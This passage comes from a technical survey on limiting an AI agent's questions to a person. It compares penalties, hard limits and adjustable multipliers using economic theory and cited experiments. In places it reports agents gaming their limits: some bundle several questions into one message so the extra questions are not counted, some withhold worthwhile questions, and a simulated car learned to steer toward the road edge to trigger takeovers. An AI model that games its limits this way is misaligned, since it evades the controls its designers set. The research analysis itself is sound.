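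Letting the agent carry unused questions over to the next day has a similar effect, and the designer doesn't need to set a penalty for each question. The carry-over needs its own maximum, however, or the agent could accumulate unused questions during a quiet week and then overwhelm the person with them in one afternoon.

### Asking too early and saving too long

The thresholds above assume an agent that plans ahead. An agent that asks whenever an answer would help uses its 20 questions on the first 20 of its 100 tasks. It gains about 10 units, whereas asking the 20 most valuable questions would have gained 18. On average, 16 of those 20 come up after it has reached its limit.

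The opposite mistake is to save questions for too long. If an agent with one question left expects ten more tasks when only three are coming, it uses a threshold of 0.850 instead of 0.625, so it asks on 15% of such tasks when it should ask on 37.5%. This mistake is easy to make within a single task, where the agent seldom knows how many more doubts will arise.

*Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions* (2025) describes two ways training can fail. The agent uses up its allowance early if the reward makes asking too attractive, and never asks if the reward makes it too unattractive. The remedy is to use the backward method to calculate how many requests a given reward would produce, adjust the reward until that number matches the allowance, and only then train the agent. The number of requests matches the allowance only on average, so the agent can still exceed it on a single task.

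A simpler way to keep an agent from using up its questions early is a cooldown, a number of steps after each request during which it cannot ask again. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika J H, 2025) presents SPARQ, a method for robots that ask for corrections while they learn. SPARQ combines a cooldown with a hard limit and a small penalty per request. Outside the cooldown, the robot asks if its performance has dropped by more than a set amount or has not improved for a set number of steps. The researchers suggest adjusting the cooldown until the average rate of asking matches the allowance.

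For 20 questions and 100 tasks, that would mean a cooldown of four tasks. This spreads the questions over the day so the person doesn't get many at once, but it doesn't make the agent choose better ones. An agent that asks at every opportunity would ask about every fifth task, however little the answer helped, and would still gain only about 10 units. A cooldown therefore needs to be combined with a threshold for the value of asking. It also blocks urgent questions and follow-ups, so a designer may want to let the agent override it when that value is very high.

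In the experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a cube. It succeeded 61% of the time without help and 100% of the time with SPARQ, which used 13.2% of the allowance. Asking at every step also led to 100% success but used 26.6% of the allowance. Asking at random moments matched SPARQ's success rate and used 12.6%. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the task, where help is useful at almost any moment. Even constant asking used only about a quarter of the allowance on average, so the experiment shows little about how a robot behaves when its questions are running out.

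Hoarding is harder to detect, because an unused question may have been unnecessary. With a limit of three, the agents tested by Zhang and colleagues sent an average of 1.90 optional messages per conversation. Some conversations needed no more than that, but others may have failed with questions left, and the average doesn't distinguish between them.

One of their follow-up tests gives a better idea of the remedy. The agents had a review step in which the model checked each proposed question and could block it. In an online shop, this step blocked 29% of the questions, and 23% of sessions ended without any. A revised rule allowed a block only if the model could point to an earlier answer, name a tool that would return the answer, or explain why no answer would change its actions. The model could no longer block a question to save the allowance. Blocks fell to 10%, sessions without a question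 fell to 7%, and the reward rose from 40.0 to 45.2 points out of 100.

The model had often mistaken options listed on a product page, such as the available waist sizes, for the shopper's own preferences, so hoarding was probably not the main cause of the original blocks. The revised rule also seemed to hurt performance in a different setting, a retail help desk, where the reward fell by 9.4 points in development runs, although the margin of error included no change.

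Telling an agent about a limit can even make it ask more. In the same shop, agents with a limit of three questions required 10% more effort from the shopper, by the researchers' measure, than agents without a limit. The limit itself could only have reduced asking, so the increase must come from the sentence in the prompt that announced it. Some models apparently treat "at most three questions" as a suggestion to ask three. The extra questions did not always lower performance. One model, Llama 4 Maverick, asked 0.36 more questions per session and scored 3.3 points higher.

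### Several questions in one message

If the limit applies to messages, an agent can add more questions to a message without using up any more of its limit. It then has reason to include any question that might help at all, even when it needs a strong reason to send the message.

Zhang and colleagues found some bundling of this kind. Without a limit, 52.5% of the agents' optional messages contained more than one question. The share rose to 55.2% with a limit of three and 64.1% with a limit of one. The average message grew only from 1.9 questions to 2.1. A limit of one reduced the number of messages by 70% and the number of separate questions by 68%, so bundling undid very little of the reduction.

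Bundling matters more where one message can settle most of a task. In the online shop, a single message could ask about size, colour and price together, and agents limited to one message kept 93% of the reward that unlimited asking would have added. In the other three customer-service settings, they kept 20% to 35%.

Some bundling helps the person, since three related questions in one message interrupt them once instead of three times. But if the limit counts messages, an agent can add a routine question to an informative one without it counting. A designer can prevent this by counting decisions instead of messages, as Ning and colleagues do when they score phone agents. A message that asks for a date and a seat counts as two requests, while one that offers three possible seats counts as one, because the user has a single decision to make.

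If the limit counted only decisions, the agent would have no reason to group them and might interrupt three times instead of once. The limit can count both messages and decisions. If each message counts as one point and each decision in it as half a point, three questions use 2.5 points when sent together and 4.5 points when sent separately.

### Long tasks and short tasks

The same limit for every task is too loose for short tasks and too tight for long ones. Suppose a short task raises two doubts and a long one raises ten, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 in each task, and the agent may ask three questions per task. It asks about both doubts in the short task, however trivial they are, and the three most valuable in the long one, for a total gain of about 3.55 units. If the tasks shared a limit of six questions, the agent could ask about the six most valuable of the 12 doubts and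 gain 4.5 units. With only five shared questions, the number it used under the separate limits, it would still gain almost 4.

A shared allowance is therefore one remedy, and scaling the limit to the task is another. *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (2018) gives an indoor navigation agent an allowance proportional to the number of moves its task should take. The researchers took that number from the shortest route during training. Because the agent must not know the route in testing, they then estimated the number from earlier trips between the same types of room. Task length is only a rough guide to how much help an agent needs, though, since a long, repetitive task may raise no doubts.

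*Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) bases the allowance on *K*, the known minimum number of questions each training task requires. The researchers trained separate agents with allowances of *K*, *K* + 1, *K* + 2 and *K* + 4. Training rewarded relevant questions and penalized only questions beyond the allowance. Agents with larger allowances succeeded more often but also asked more questions. Outside a dataset, nobody knows *K* in advance, so a designer would have to estimate it from similar tasks.

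### Training agents to obey a stated limit

A person may want to allow five questions today and one tomorrow, and training a new agent for each number would be impractical. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (October 2026) tested whether one agent can learn to follow whatever budget is given in its prompt. Their budgets cover steps, tokens (the units of text a model writes) and API calls (requests to other software), but not questions to people, so the results are only a guide to what might work for questions.

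The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. The agents completed requests in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that they operate by writing Python, and moved through BabyAI, a simple grid world. Every observation included the total budget and the amount left, much like Asmar and Kochenderfer's counter. Even with this information, the larger model solved only 37% of AppWorld tasks within a 36-step budget before training, and the smaller one solved only 19%.

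The researchers then compared ten ways of including the budget in a reward that gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. For each budget, they measured the share of tasks an agent solved without exceeding it. The table shows eight of the rewards, with the share of budgets at which each came first and how many percentage points it fell below the best reward on average.

| Reward | How it treats overspending | Came first | Average gap |
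|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | Subtracts a learned penalty for any overspending and another that grows with its size | 10.8% | 2.92 |
| Gate | Gives 0, even for a success | 12.4% | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Subtracts a penalty that grows from the first unit spent | 11.6% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Subtracts a penalty that rises smoothly with the excess, up to 1 | 20.1% | 3.82 |
| Gate-Neg | Gives −1, even for a success | 16.1% | 6.00 |
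| Rate | Subtracts a learned penalty for any overspending | 3.1% | 7.46 |
| Trunc | Stops the attempt at the limit | 6.6% | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | Subtracts a penalty in proportion to the excess, up to 0.5 | 3.1% | 14.01 |

The gaps between the top four are too small to rank them, since most comparisons rest on a single training run. Linear-Mag is too mild, because a success that uses twice the budget still earns 0.5, more than any failure. Agents trained with Gate-Neg generally kept to the budget best but solved fewer tasks. Gate-Neg scores a failure within the budget above a success outside it, which probably makes the agent give up too readily as it approaches the limit. If the limit were on questions, a reward like this could easily lead the agent to hoard them.

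Gate did clearly better than Trunc, although neither rewards a success that goes over budget. Gate lets the attempt continue, so the agent can learn from what it did after the limit, while Trunc removes that part from training. This suggests letting an agent exceed its question limit in simulation, where answers are easy to supply, and withholding the reward when it does. The comparison is loose because Trunc ends the whole attempt, whereas an agent that has run out of questions can still finish its task alone.

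The trained agents also responded to budgets they had not seen in training, and under step budgets they kept much of their advantage on harder tasks and on a separate set of personal-assistant tasks. They also bundled their API calls, as the prompt had advised. Agents trained with three of the better rewards made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Software can handle several calls at once, but a person might mind getting several questions at once.

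No reward produced perfect compliance, and Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff. Likewise, an agent trained to respect a limit on questions would still need a counter that removes the option to ask once it reaches zero.

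## When a penalty and a limit lead to different questions

In the running example, a penalty of 0.8 per question and a limit of 20% of tasks both lead the agent to ask about the 20 tasks where an answer is worth more than 0.8. A designer who knows how the value of an answer varies across tasks can convert a penalty into an equivalent limit, or the reverse. The choice between them matters when the tasks change or the agent's estimates are wrong.

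### The equivalence theorem

Franc and colleagues consider a penalty for declining, a maximum error rate, and a minimum share of cases that the machine must handle itself. The minimum share limits asking, since an agent that must handle at least 80% of tasks alone can ask about at most 20%.

They prove that all three lead to the same rule. The rule compares the expected loss with a threshold and, if the two are equal, chooses at random with a set probability. Only the threshold and that probability differ among the three.

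Like Chow's rule, the theorem doesn't account for mistakes by the helper. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, consider a reviewer who can be wrong. If the reviewer has time for *k* cases, the best policy sends the *k* cases with the largest expected saving, or fewer if fewer than *k* have a positive expected saving.

The random choice matters when many tasks have the same value. Suppose an answer is worth 0.9 on ten tasks, 0.6 on 30 and 0.1 on the other 60. At a 20% rate, the agent asks about the first ten and a random ten of the next 30. No penalty reliably produces this. The agent asks 40 questions if the penalty is just below 0.6 and ten if it is just above. At exactly 0.6, it has no reason to prefer any number from ten to 40. Ties like this are likely if an agent states its confidence only in round numbers.

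The theorem assumes that the designer knows the probability distribution of tasks and outcomes, and that each task is drawn independently from it. It also applies to the expected rate of questions, so the number on any one day can differ. If each of 100 daily tasks independently has a 20% chance of clearing the threshold for asking, the agent asks 20 questions a day on average, with a standard deviation of 4, and occasionally asks 28 or more. A hard limit of 20 a day prevents this, but the threshold then has to change with the number of questions left.

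### Harder and easier days

Suppose the tasks get harder, and the value of asking now runs from 0 to 2. With a penalty of 0.8, the agent asks for help on about 60 tasks. With a 20% rate, it still asks for help on about 20, and the threshold rises to 1.6. On an easy day, with values from 0 to 0.5, the 20% rate lowers the threshold to 0.4.

| Day | Values of asking | Questions, penalty of 0.8 | Net gain, penalty | Threshold, 20% rate | Net gain, 20% rate |
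|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −7 |
| Ordinary | 0 to 1 | 20 | 2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Hard | 0 to 2 | 60 | 36 | 1.6 | 20 |

The net gains assume that every question really costs the person 0.8. In that case, the penalty is better on both unusual days, because the rate suppresses 40 worthwhile questions on the hard day and produces 20 routine ones on the easy day.

But the person may not be able to cope with 60 questions. Suppose they answer a random 20 of them carefully and approve the rest without reading. The answers then add 28 units of reward, compared with 36 under the 20% rate, and the person has dealt with three times as many messages.

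A fixed rate also hides changes in how hard the tasks are. Under a penalty, a jump from 20 questions to 60 lets the person see that the tasks have become harder. Under a 20% rate, the number of questions stays the same and only the agent's threshold for asking changes. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026), which models decisions to override a rule for particular households, makes a similar distinction. In its model, the threshold depends on the units used to measure welfare, but an observer sees only how often the gain from an override exceeds the threshold.

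The thresholds of a hard limit scale in the same way. With one question left, the thresholds on the last three tasks were 0, 0.5 and 0.625, counting back from the end. If every value doubles, they become 0, 1 and 1.25, and the agent asks about the same tasks as before. The agent has to know that the values have doubled to make this adjustment. An agent with a limit of 20 that keeps its old threshold of 0.8 will ask about 60% of the tasks it sees and run out of questions after about 33 tasks. It gains about 28 units instead of 36.

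Under a percentage rate, the number of questions grows with the number of tasks. If the agent gets 200 ordinary tasks in a day, it asks 40 questions under either the penalty or the 20% rate. Only a limit on the count keeps it to 20 questions, by raising the threshold to 0.9.

### Wrong estimates

Now suppose the tasks are ordinary but the agent halves its estimate of every value. Its highest estimate is 0.5, so with a penalty of 0.8 it asks no questions and loses the 18 units of reward that the answers would have added. A rule that has the agent ask about the top 20% is unaffected, because halving every estimate leaves their order unchanged. If the agent doubles its estimates instead, it asks 60 questions under the same penalty. The answers add 42 units of reward, but the workload cost to the person is 48 units.

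A penalty therefore needs calibrated values, while a rate needs only a correct ranking. Franc and colleagues define a proper uncertainty score as any score that puts cases in the same order as their expected loss. Replacing the expected loss with such a score, and resetting the threshold to match, gives the same optimal rule. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) likewise treats the performance of a model that can abstain as depending on how well its confidence score ranks its answers.

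Recalibration, which corrects an agent's stated probabilities, may therefore not improve the agent's choices under a rate rule. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, note that a correction that preserves the order of the scores selects exactly the same cases at any fixed rate. In their tests on image classifiers of three sizes, temperature scaling, the most common correction, clearly improved calibration but hardly narrowed the gap between the classifiers' choices and those of a perfect ranking. Temperature scaling can reorder some cases when there are more than two classes, but the effect is small. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most, because it changes which cases look doubtful.

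When requests for help carry a penalty, recalibrating a model's confidence can greatly reduce the total loss. Yu and colleagues studied a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day, which can harm salmon. They set the loss from a missed warm day at 100 units, a false alarm at 3 and an expert's review at 1. With a deliberately overconfident classifier, a rule based on its raw confidence led to a loss of 1.478 units a day. When a second model re-estimated the chance of error from past mistakes, the loss fell to 0.566.

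With their main classifier, which was already fairly well calibrated, the second model ranked errors slightly better but raised the cost from 0.416 to 0.567 units a day. The expert had to review 44% of days instead of 31%. At these costs, reviewing a day that the classifier labels cool is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 1%. The second model had only 1,195 training examples, which is probably too few to tell a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%.

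The agent also has to rank cases by the value of asking, which is a stricter requirement than ranking them by its confidence. In the river example, a 5% chance of error on a day called cool puts 5 units at risk, while a 40% chance on a day called warm puts only 1.2 at risk. A rule that asked about the least certain cases would choose the day called warm, even though asking is worth more on the day called cool.

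For the same reason, a distortion that preserves the order of the agent's probabilities can still change the order of its questions. Suppose an answer raises the chance of success by 0.1 on a task with stakes of 10, and by 0.6 on a task with stakes of 1. Multiplied by the stakes, the answers are worth 1 and 0.6. An agent that squares both probabilities calculates values of 0.1 and 0.36, and wrongly asks about the second task first.

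Unfamiliar tasks can spoil both the calibration and the ranking, as Rabanser and Papernot found with corrupted images and with scans from a different hospital. Yu and colleagues applied their river classifier to ten other measuring stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, but the rule based on its confidence flagged only 8% to 36% of days for review. Fixed review rates of 10%, 30% and 50% did not solve this because no method was consistently best at choosing which days to review. With a perfect reviewer, reviewing every day cost least at eight of the ten stations. An agent in a new environment may similarly need to ask about everything for a while. A 20% rate would not allow this, and a penalty would discourage it if the agent is overconfident.

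The agent's estimates look the same on an easy day as on a day when it underestimates everything. On both days the penalty stops the questions and the rate keeps them, so the penalty is right on the easy day and the rate is right on the other. To tell the two days apart, a designer needs evidence other than the estimates, for instance from having the agent ask about a few random tasks below the threshold and checking what the answers were worth.

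### Weitzman's comparison

Regulators face a similar choice when they decide whether to tax or cap pollution. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, observes that a price and a quantity limit have the same effect when the regulator knows everything, so any advantage of one over the other must come from uncertainty. He derives a formula for that advantage.

The rest of this section applies his result to an agent's questions, which he does not discuss. He does mention that the model can describe rationing a scarce good such as gasoline, if a user's benefit replaces a firm's cost, with the sign reversed. Here the scarce good is the person's attention and the user is the agent. The designer sets a penalty or a limit before knowing how hard the day will be, and the agent responds after finding out.

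Suppose the agent asks its most valuable questions first. Each question is worth *b* less than the one before and burdens the person *d* more. On a given day, the value of every question shifts by the same random amount *ε*, with mean zero and variance *s*².

The designer sets the limit at the number of questions that is best on an average day, and sets the penalty so that the agent asks that same number. At that number, the value of one more question equals the burden it puts on the person. On a day when every question is worth *ε* more, the agent still asks the usual number under the limit. Under the penalty, it keeps asking until the value of another question falls to the penalty, which takes *ε*/*b* extra questions.

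The first extra question brings a net gain of about *ε*, and the net gain falls by *b* + *d* with each one after it. In total, *x* extra questions bring *εx* − (*b* + *d*)*x*²/2. Putting in *x* = *ε*/*b* gives

*ε*²/*b* − (*b* + *d*)*ε*²/(2*b*²) = *ε*²(*b* − *d*)/(2*b*²)

The same expression holds on easy days, when *ε* is negative and the agent asks fewer questions than usual. Averaging over all days replaces *ε*² with *s*²:

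advantage of the penalty = *s*² × (*b* − *d*) / (2*b*²)

The penalty is better than the limit when *b* is larger than *d*, that is, when the value of further questions falls faster than their cost to the person rises. With *b* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.3, the penalty is 0.36 units a day better than the limit if *d* is 0.02 and 0.9 units a day worse if *d* is 0.3.

To see where these numbers come from, suppose the *q*th question of an average day is worth 2 − 0.1*q*, and that half of all days are hard and half easy, with values 0.3 higher or lower. In the case where *d* is 0.02, let the *q*th question cost the person 1.4 + 0.02*q*. In the case where *d* is 0.3, let it cost 0.3*q*. In both cases the fifth question costs 1.5, so the designer chooses between a penalty of 1.5 and a limit of five. (Fractions of a question are averages over many days.)

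| | Cost rises slowly (*d* = 0.02) | Cost rises steeply (*d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of questions, hard day and easy day | 7.5 and 2.5 | 5.75 and 4.25 |
| Number under the penalty | 8 and 2 | 8 and 2 |
| Number under the limit | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Average daily loss from the penalty | 0.015 | 1.013 |
| Average daily loss from the limit | 0.375 | 0.113 |

The best response to a shift is *ε*/(*b* + *d*) extra questions. The penalty produces *ε*/*b*, which is always too many, and the limit produces none. When *b* and *d* are equal, the best response is halfway between these two amounts, and the penalty and the limit do equally well.

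Weitzman adds that a price, here the penalty, can perform far worse than a quantity, here the limit. This happens when *b* is close to zero, as it is for an agent with many similar tasks, because a small shift in values then greatly changes the number of questions the agent asks under a penalty. In the running example, each question is worth only 0.01 less than the one before, so a rise of 0.1 in every value brings ten more questions a day. The limit is better in this example if the workload cost of the 21st question is more than 0.2 above that of the first.

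### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that value and cost both follow straight lines, and that a hard day adds the same amount to every value. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* (1984) identifies these as key assumptions of this kind of analysis and replaces them with curves estimated from data and multiplicative errors. The earlier example of a hard day breaks the second assumption because doubling every value also changes *b*.

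The designer must also be unable to adjust the penalty during the day, since a penalty that changed immediately with events would remove the difference. The agent must also use its whole limit even on easy days, because Weitzman's quantity is an order that a firm has to meet, while a limit on questions is only a maximum.

Two more assumptions could easily change the answer. The first is that hard days for the agent are unrelated to bad days for the person. Random changes in the person's cost do not matter by themselves, because they hurt the penalty and the limit equally. But a server failure may give the agent harder tasks and the person less time. Weitzman shows how to correct for this. Here, the correction subtracts the covariance of the two shifts, divided by *b*, from the penalty's advantage. If the person's cost also varies with a standard deviation of 0.3, a correlation of 0.4 is enough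 to eliminate the advantage of 0.36.

The second is that the agent knows what its questions are worth. Weitzman's firms eventually discover their own costs by trial and error, but a miscalibrated agent may never discover its mistake. Suppose its estimates for the day are all too high or too low by a random amount with variance *m*², unrelated to the true shift. Repeating the derivation gives

advantage of the penalty = [*s*²(*b* − *d*) − *m*²(*b* + *d*)] / (2*b*²)

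The error does not affect the limit, because it does not change the ranking. With *b* = 0.1, *d* = 0.02 and *s* = 0.3, the penalty remains better only if *m* is below about 0.245. So a limit is better for an agent whose estimates drift nearly as much as the true values do, even when the cost to the person hardly rises.

Sharing one person among several agents favours the penalty. Weitzman finds that a price does better as the number of independent producers grows, because their surprises partly cancel out. If *n* agents divide the same work and their hard days are unrelated, *d*/*n* replaces *d* in the numerator of the original formula. With *d* = 0.3, the penalty is worse than a limit by 0.9 for one agent, but better than separate limits by about 0.11 for four. A shared limit would also remove the waste of separate limits if it went to the most valuable questions. Less cancels out when the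 agents run on the same model and work on the same project, since their hard days will tend to coincide.

### Combining a penalty and a limit

A designer who doesn't know *b* and *d* can combine a penalty with a limit. Stranlund (2009), in *A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading*, credits the argument for combining them to Marc Roberts and Michael Spence (1976). Their scheme gives firms a fixed supply of pollution permits but lets them exceed it for a fee. A pure tax and a pure cap are special cases of this scheme, so the best combination cannot be worse than either and is usually better.

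For an agent, the equivalent is a number of free questions followed by a penalty for each further one. In the example where the person's cost rises steeply, suppose the agent gets four free questions and then a penalty of 1.7 for each extra one. It asks six on a hard day and four on an easy one, close to the best numbers of 5.75 and 4.25. The average loss is 0.0125 units a day, compared with 0.113 for the limit alone and 1.013 for the penalty alone. This example has only two types of day, so two settings can nearly fit both. With a wider range of days, more of the loss would remain.

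The settings in this example follow a general pattern. Stranlund proves that the best combination has fewer permits than a pure cap, and a fee above the best pure tax whenever each further unit of pollution does more harm than the last. The free allowance of requests should therefore be smaller than a limit used without a penalty, and the penalty on requests beyond it should be higher than a penalty used alone.

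The agent will use penalty-free questions on trivial matters on a quiet day. The original scheme addressed this problem with a subsidy for firms that stayed below their permits. A small penalty on the first four questions would have the same effect. Stranlund also mentions a proposal to limit how far firms can exceed their permits. For an agent, this would mean an absolute maximum number of questions, set above the penalty-free allowance.

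How much is gained by combining a penalty with a limit depends on how well the better of the two works alone. Pizer (1997), in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, simulated climate policy and estimated a gain of $337 billion from the best tax and $69 billion from the best permit system. The best combination did only slightly better than the tax. But even a less than ideal combination, with a strict target and a high fee, did much better than permits alone with the same target. This suggests that a combination mainly protects against a badly chosen limit, though the dollar figures don't apply to an agent's questions.

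Letting the agent carry unused questions over, or borrow them from the next day, is a weaker compromise. Weitzman (2018), in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing*, proves that in a two-period model, one of the two simpler policies, a fixed price or a fixed quantity, always does better than banking and borrowing. In the example, suppose the agent has ten questions for two days and knows in advance how hard each day will be. If one day is hard and the other easy, it asks eight questions on the hard day and two on the easy one, as it would under the penalty. If the days are alike, it asks five on each, as it would under the limit. The result is a mixture of the results under the penalty and the limit, so it can't beat the better of the two. Carrying questions over can still make sense for a designer who has to use a limit but suspects that a penalty would have been better.

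The charge can also rise gradually. In *Optimal Rewards for Economic Regulation*, Weitzman (1978) shows that the best payment scheme for a firm combines a price with a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from a target. If the uncertainties are independent, the weight on the squared term equals the rate at which the marginal benefit changes, which is *d* in the version for questions. In the steep example, the charge for the *q*th question is 1.5 + 0.3(*q* − 5), or 0.3*q*, which equals the question's cost to the person. An agent facing this charge would ask the best number of questions every day.

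When several agents each face a charge that rises with the number of their own questions, one agent may drop a sixth question that is worth more than the first question another agent asks. In *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) study a similar charge, a price that rises with the amount a firm pollutes. Firms that pollute different amounts then face different prices, so the total cost of reducing pollution is higher than it needs to be.

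## An average limit enforced by an adjustable penalty

With an average limit, a designer who wants about 20 questions a day only has to state that number. A simple rule then raises the penalty after a period with too many questions and lowers it after a period with too few. This adjustable penalty is the multiplier. A fixed penalty of 0.8 would produce the same average in the running example, but in practice a designer would struggle to find the right value, because nobody knows in advance how the values of asking vary, and they change as the agent learns.

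### The constrained problem

Researchers call the underlying problem a constrained Markov decision process. It is ordinary reinforcement learning with a cap on some second quantity besides the reward. Let *R* be the task reward in a period, *N* the number of questions and *C* the limit. The agent should find the policy that does the following, where E stands for the average over many periods:

maximize E[*R*] subject to E[*N*] ≤ *C*

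The usual approach moves the limit into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

*L* = E[*R*] − *λ*(E[*N*] − *C*)

Here *λ* is the multiplier. For any given *λ*, the term *λC* is constant, so the policy that maximizes *L* is the best policy under a fixed penalty of *λ*. Ordinary training methods can find this policy. The remaining problem is to find the right *λ*.

In the running example, an agent with a penalty of *λ* gains 50(1 − *λ*²) units and asks 100(1 − *λ*) questions. With *C* = 20, the highest possible *L* is therefore 50(1 − *λ*)² + 20*λ*. For every *λ*, this is an upper bound on what a policy that respects the limit can gain, so the most useful *λ* is the one that gives the lowest bound. The lowest bound is 18, at *λ* = 0.8, and this equals the gain from asking the 20 most valuable questions. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and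 colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that the lowest bound always equals the highest gain possible within the limit in problems of this kind.

At the solution, the multiplier is also the shadow price of a question. The best gain from *C* questions is *C* − *C*²/200, which rises at a rate of 1 − *C*/100 per question, or 0.8 at a limit of 20. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) applies this to agents that decide when to interrupt someone. The agent stays silent unless speaking is still better after subtracting the shadow price. A designer can also use the multiplier to check the limit. If the actual workload cost of a question is about 0.2, a multiplier that settles at 0.8 is a sign that the limit is too tight.

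### Raising and lowering the multiplier

After each period, the standard rule changes the multiplier in proportion to the excess:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(*N* − *C*))

The step size *η* sets how much each excess question adds. Starting from a multiplier of 0.5 and a limit of 20, two step sizes give very different results:

| Round | Multiplier, step 0.005 | Questions | Multiplier, step 0.02 | Questions |
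|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 35 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.725 | 27.5 | 0.7 | 30 |
| 4 | 0.7625 | 23.75 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 5 | 0.781 | 21.9 | 0.7 | 30 |

Each round multiplies the multiplier's distance from 0.8 by 1 − 100*η*. With the smaller step, the distance halves each time. With the larger one, the multiplier overshoots to 1.1, which stops all questions for a round, and then alternates between 0.7 and 0.9 forever. The average is still 20 questions, and the average gain is only slightly lower, at 17.5 units instead of 18, but the person gets 30 questions one day and 10 the next.

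A very small step makes the multiplier slow to adjust. Each excess question adds *η* to the multiplier, so raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 takes a total excess of 0.3/*η*, which is 60 questions over the limit at a step of 0.005 and 600 at a step of 0.0005. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues describe the multiplier as a memory of how far the agent has missed its target. Because the multiplier cannot fall below zero, the agent cannot build up unlimited credit in a quiet month and then ask a flood of questions.

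The right step also depends on the scale of the reward. If the stakes are ten times higher, the multiplier eventually settles at 8 and the agent still asks 20 questions, which is an advantage over a fixed penalty. But a step of 0.005 then closes only 5% of the distance to 8 per round instead of half. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) encountered this problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* and rescaled the penalty's influence on each training update to match that of the reward. Learning was then nearly identical when they made rewards ten times larger or smaller.

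### Why the multiplier oscillates in training

The table assumes that the agent adopts a new threshold as soon as the multiplier changes. A model in training has to learn the new threshold, which takes many rounds. Suppose the threshold moves only a tenth of the way to the multiplier in each round. The step of 0.005, which worked smoothly before, now causes large swings. The multiplier keeps rising for as long as the agent asks more than 20 questions a day. After eight rounds the agent is down to 20, but the multiplier is at 1.35, still above the threshold. The threshold therefore keeps rising, and by round 14 the agent asks nothing. The multiplier then falls too far, and by round 28 the agent asks 35 questions a day.

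Stooke and colleagues explain this pattern with control theory. The standard rule adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control, and the sum is largest just when the error reaches zero. Their remedy adds two terms:

*λ* = max(0, *K*ₚ × current excess + *K*ᵢ × accumulated excess + *K*d × latest increase)

The proportional term responds at once to the current excess, and the derivative term responds to a rise in the number of questions before the number passes the limit. Engineers call the combination of these two with the integral term PID control. In the lagging example, a proportional term of 0.02 per excess question is enough to keep the agent from falling below 15 questions, and the agent then settles near 20.

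The accumulated term is still needed because a proportional term alone gives no penalty when the agent is at its limit, so the agent would settle above that limit. With a proportional penalty of 0.1 per excess question, it would ask about 27 questions a day.

In the experiments, simulated robots had to reach targets while limiting contact with hazards. The standard rule produced overshoot or oscillation in most environments. A larger step removed the swings but cut the reward, apparently because the penalty jumped from one extreme to the other. Adding the proportional term damped the swings and kept the reward high over a wide range of step sizes.

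Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) found the same instability when they limited help in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*. A simulated car learned to drive under a guardian, a trained program that took over whenever the car chose an action to which the guardian assigned a very low probability. The researchers then tested the car without the guardian. When trained with no limit on takeovers, the car had learned to steer for the edge of the road, where the guardian would always take over, and it completed none of its test drives. With a limit, it completed 67% under the standard rule and 85% under PID control, the latter about as many as the guardian's own driving program. The car never requested these takeovers, so the experiment provides little evidence about choosing good questions, but it does show how completely an agent can come to depend on unlimited, competent help.

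PID control adds its own settings, as *CSPO* (2026) points out, and they can be hard to get right. In a test with several limits at once, *LOCU* (2026) found PID control relatively stable only within a narrow range of settings. That could matter for an agent with separate limits on messages and on decisions.

Later work has tried to make the multiplier less sensitive. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, estimate how much of the change in cost comes from factors other than the multiplier, such as the policy's own learning, and cancel out that part. They also start the limit at the agent's current level and tighten it gradually. On simulated robot tasks, their method reduced the rate of violations by up to 74%. The gradual limit would be easy to apply to questions. An agent that now asks 50 a day could start with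 a limit of 50, lowered to 20 over several weeks.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) show in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* why dropping the step size and solving for the best multiplier after each round fails. With the policy held fixed, the exact solution is zero if the agent asked 19 questions and the highest permitted penalty if it asked 21. Their method smooths out this jump. It also takes into account how many questions the agent asked in its highest-scoring attempts, so the penalty can rise before the average exceeds the limit.

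### A limit on clarifying questions

Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, applied the standard rule to questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small programming model, on tasks with descriptions from a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete specifications. The model could submit its code or ask questions, which another language model answered from the full specification. The limit applied to individual questions rather than messages, so putting several questions in one message brought no advantage. After each batch of 32 tasks, the multiplier changed by 0.1 times the average excess over the limit.

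The table shows the results on 417 new tasks. Where there are two numbers, they come from two training runs with the same limit.

| Limit per task | Questions per task | Share of code tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
| 0.5 | About 0.45 | 68.3% and 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 and 0.78 | 74.8% and 76.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 and 1.07 | 77.8% and 76.4% |

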